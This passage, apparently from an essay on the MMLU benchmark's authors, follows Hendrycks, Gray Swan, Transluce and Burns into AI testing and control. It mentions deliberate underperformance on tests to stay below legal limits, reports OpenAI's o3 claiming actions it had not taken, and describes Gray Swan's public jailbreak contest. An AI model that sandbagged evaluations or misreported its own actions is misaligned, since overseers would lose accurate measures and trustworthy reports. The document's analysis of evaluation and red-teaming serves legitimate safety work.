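A puzzle like this needs one best answer. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 continues with 32 if each number doubles. But 31 also fits, because 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 are the largest numbers of regions you can make by joining one to six points on a circle with straight lines. Most people prefer 32 because doubling is simpler. Mathematicians can measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given sequence. No general method can calculate it, but Hendrycks said it is possible in some cases,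 and his puzzles used those.

Even with such a test, a limit of "threefold a year" needs a quantity that can triple, which a score of 60% cannot do. Hendrycks mentioned improvements in efficiency, which could be measured by fixing a score and tracking how much computing a developer needs to reach it. If reaching 60% takes 100 units of computing one year and 10 the next, efficiency has improved tenfold. The choice of limit also matters more over time because growth compounds. After five years, threefold annual growth comes to a factor of 243, tenfold to 100,000 and a hundredfold to 10 billion.

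Hendrycks did not discuss how a legal limit would change companies' incentives. Companies wanted high MMLU scores because they impressed customers, but a company close to a legal threshold would want a low score. It could train its model to do badly on the test or hide its best model. Along with test scores, a regulator would therefore need access to unreleased models and some way to tell whether a model was scoring below its ability.

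By March 2025 Hendrycks was putting more weight on particular dangers. In the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, he said it was sometimes more useful to ask when AI could do a specific risky thing, such as expert virology or cyberattacks, than when it would become generally intelligent. He also thought testing a chatbot for malicious uses before release took only about a week. Such testing is a more modest kind of governance than a worldwide speed limit, and developers can start it without an international agreement.

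### Gray Swan AI and Transluce

Gray Swan and Transluce both look for failures that a fixed exam would miss. The difference is mainly in who they do it for.

Gray Swan (2024) announced the launch of Gray Swan, a company that sells security for AI systems, on 16 July 2024. Its first products were a tool for testing AI systems and a language model built to resist attack. The company's current mission is to let people use AI "safely and securely". In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Andy Zou* described Zou as its co-founder and chief technology officer, and as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists four leaders but not Zou, so he may have changed roles since.

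Gray Swan runs a continuous public contest in which people try to make AI models break their rules. Link (2026) reports in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* that more than 15,000 people had taken part by May 2026 and had produced over a million recorded attacks. The company uses the recordings to train an automatic attacker and a filter that blocks attacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have cited Gray Swan's tests in the safety reports they publish with new models.

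This continues the 2020 aim of finding weaknesses, but these are weaknesses an attacker could exploit. MMLU's questions stay the same whether or not a model gets them right, while an attacker who fails will try something else. A good result today is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand an attack someone invents next week.

Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024. In their founding letter, they argued that AI companies have a conflict of interest and should not be the main judges of whether their own models are safe. They wanted to develop testing tools in public, where outsiders could check them, and then help companies and governments use the same methods. Steinhardt is Transluce's chief executive and still an assistant professor at Berkeley, according to the profile *Jacob Steinhardt* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

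In one of its methods, Transluce trains an AI investigator to search for rare but realistic behaviour. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 replies. A tester who reads 1,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of seeing any, but if the chatbot writes a million replies a day, it will give such advice about 100 times daily. The investigator improves its chances by learning which questions tend to produce the behaviour. Using this method, Transluce found that a publicly available model would sometimes recommend self-harm. When its staff tested OpenAI's o3 before release, they found that the model often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken.

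Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, an appeal for donations, reports that more than 25 organisations have used Docent, its tool for analysing what AI agents do. Transluce has also helped write a standard for how much access and independence outside evaluators should have. Both are closer to the kind of measurement Steinhardt called for in June 2021 than to a test of 57 subjects.

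### Collin Burns

Burns's later research was mostly about controlling models rather than testing them. At OpenAI he joined the Superalignment team, which formed in July 2023 because its members thought AI smarter than people might arrive fairly soon. He introduced the team's first paper in a talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns 2023). The paper is about how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model, since people will be the weaker supervisors if AI becomes smarter than they are. Jan Leike, who had commented on the MMLU draft, was a co-author.

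Researchers can study this today by using a small model to supervise a large one. Suppose the small model gets 60% of some questions right, and the large one would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the large model trains on the small model's flawed answers and gets 72%, it has recovered 12 of the 20 points between those two scores. The experiment needs a benchmark only to measure this recovery.

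Burns moved to Anthropic in December 2024. He almost returned to measurement in 2026, when the US Commerce Department chose him to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates the most advanced models for the government. The department then replaced him with Chris Fall. An official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had changed its plans while Burns was still being brought in. But MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that he had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a legal fight.

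### Did the aims continue, or did they change?

The organisations may be continuing what the authors set out to do in 2020. Alternatively, the authors' purposes may have changed as AI improved, and people now interpret MMLU in light of what came later. I think the first explanation is partly right for Hendrycks and Steinhardt, but the careers of the other five don't show which is correct.

Hendrycks's interest in calibration shows the clearest continuity, since it predates MMLU and still appears in the Center's Risk Index. Steinhardt's concern with measurement is on record from 2021, three years before Transluce. So neither man can have invented his interest later to make his career look consistent.

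But the MMLU paper leaves out much of what the organisations now test. It does not discuss deception, attacks, or evaluators who are independent of developers. It treats every low score as a shortcoming, whereas the Center now wants models to refuse some questions about viruses. The change had begun by 2021, when Hendrycks and Steinhardt were writing about hazardous capabilities.

The organisations also have reasons to associate themselves with a famous test. Transluce's appeal for donations says Steinhardt "designed MMLU", although in 2021 he gave Hendrycks most of the credit for the group's datasets. Gray Swan lists the 2020 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues among its research, but the company launched almost four years after the paper. Neither organisation calls MMLU a safety project, and a short biography has to simplify. Still, a reader who learned about MMLU from them could easily assume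 that it had always been part of the same safety effort.

The best evidence for continuity would be a document from the summer of 2020, such as a planning note in which the authors said they wanted to watch for dangerous abilities. Separate recollections from Burns, Zou or Mazeika would also help if they agreed. Notes that discussed only the need for a harder benchmark would support the second reading, as would a statement from an author that ChatGPT or GPT-4 had changed their mind about the risks.

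The authors' later careers are weaker evidence than either, because MMLU's success would have pushed them towards measurement whatever they first intended. People invited them to talk about benchmarks, and funders had a reason to trust them to make more. AI safety also grew quickly in these years and drew in researchers from other areas. Samuel Bowman, for example, helped make GLUE and SuperGLUE and later went to work on alignment at Anthropic, but that is little reason to think GLUE began as a safety project.
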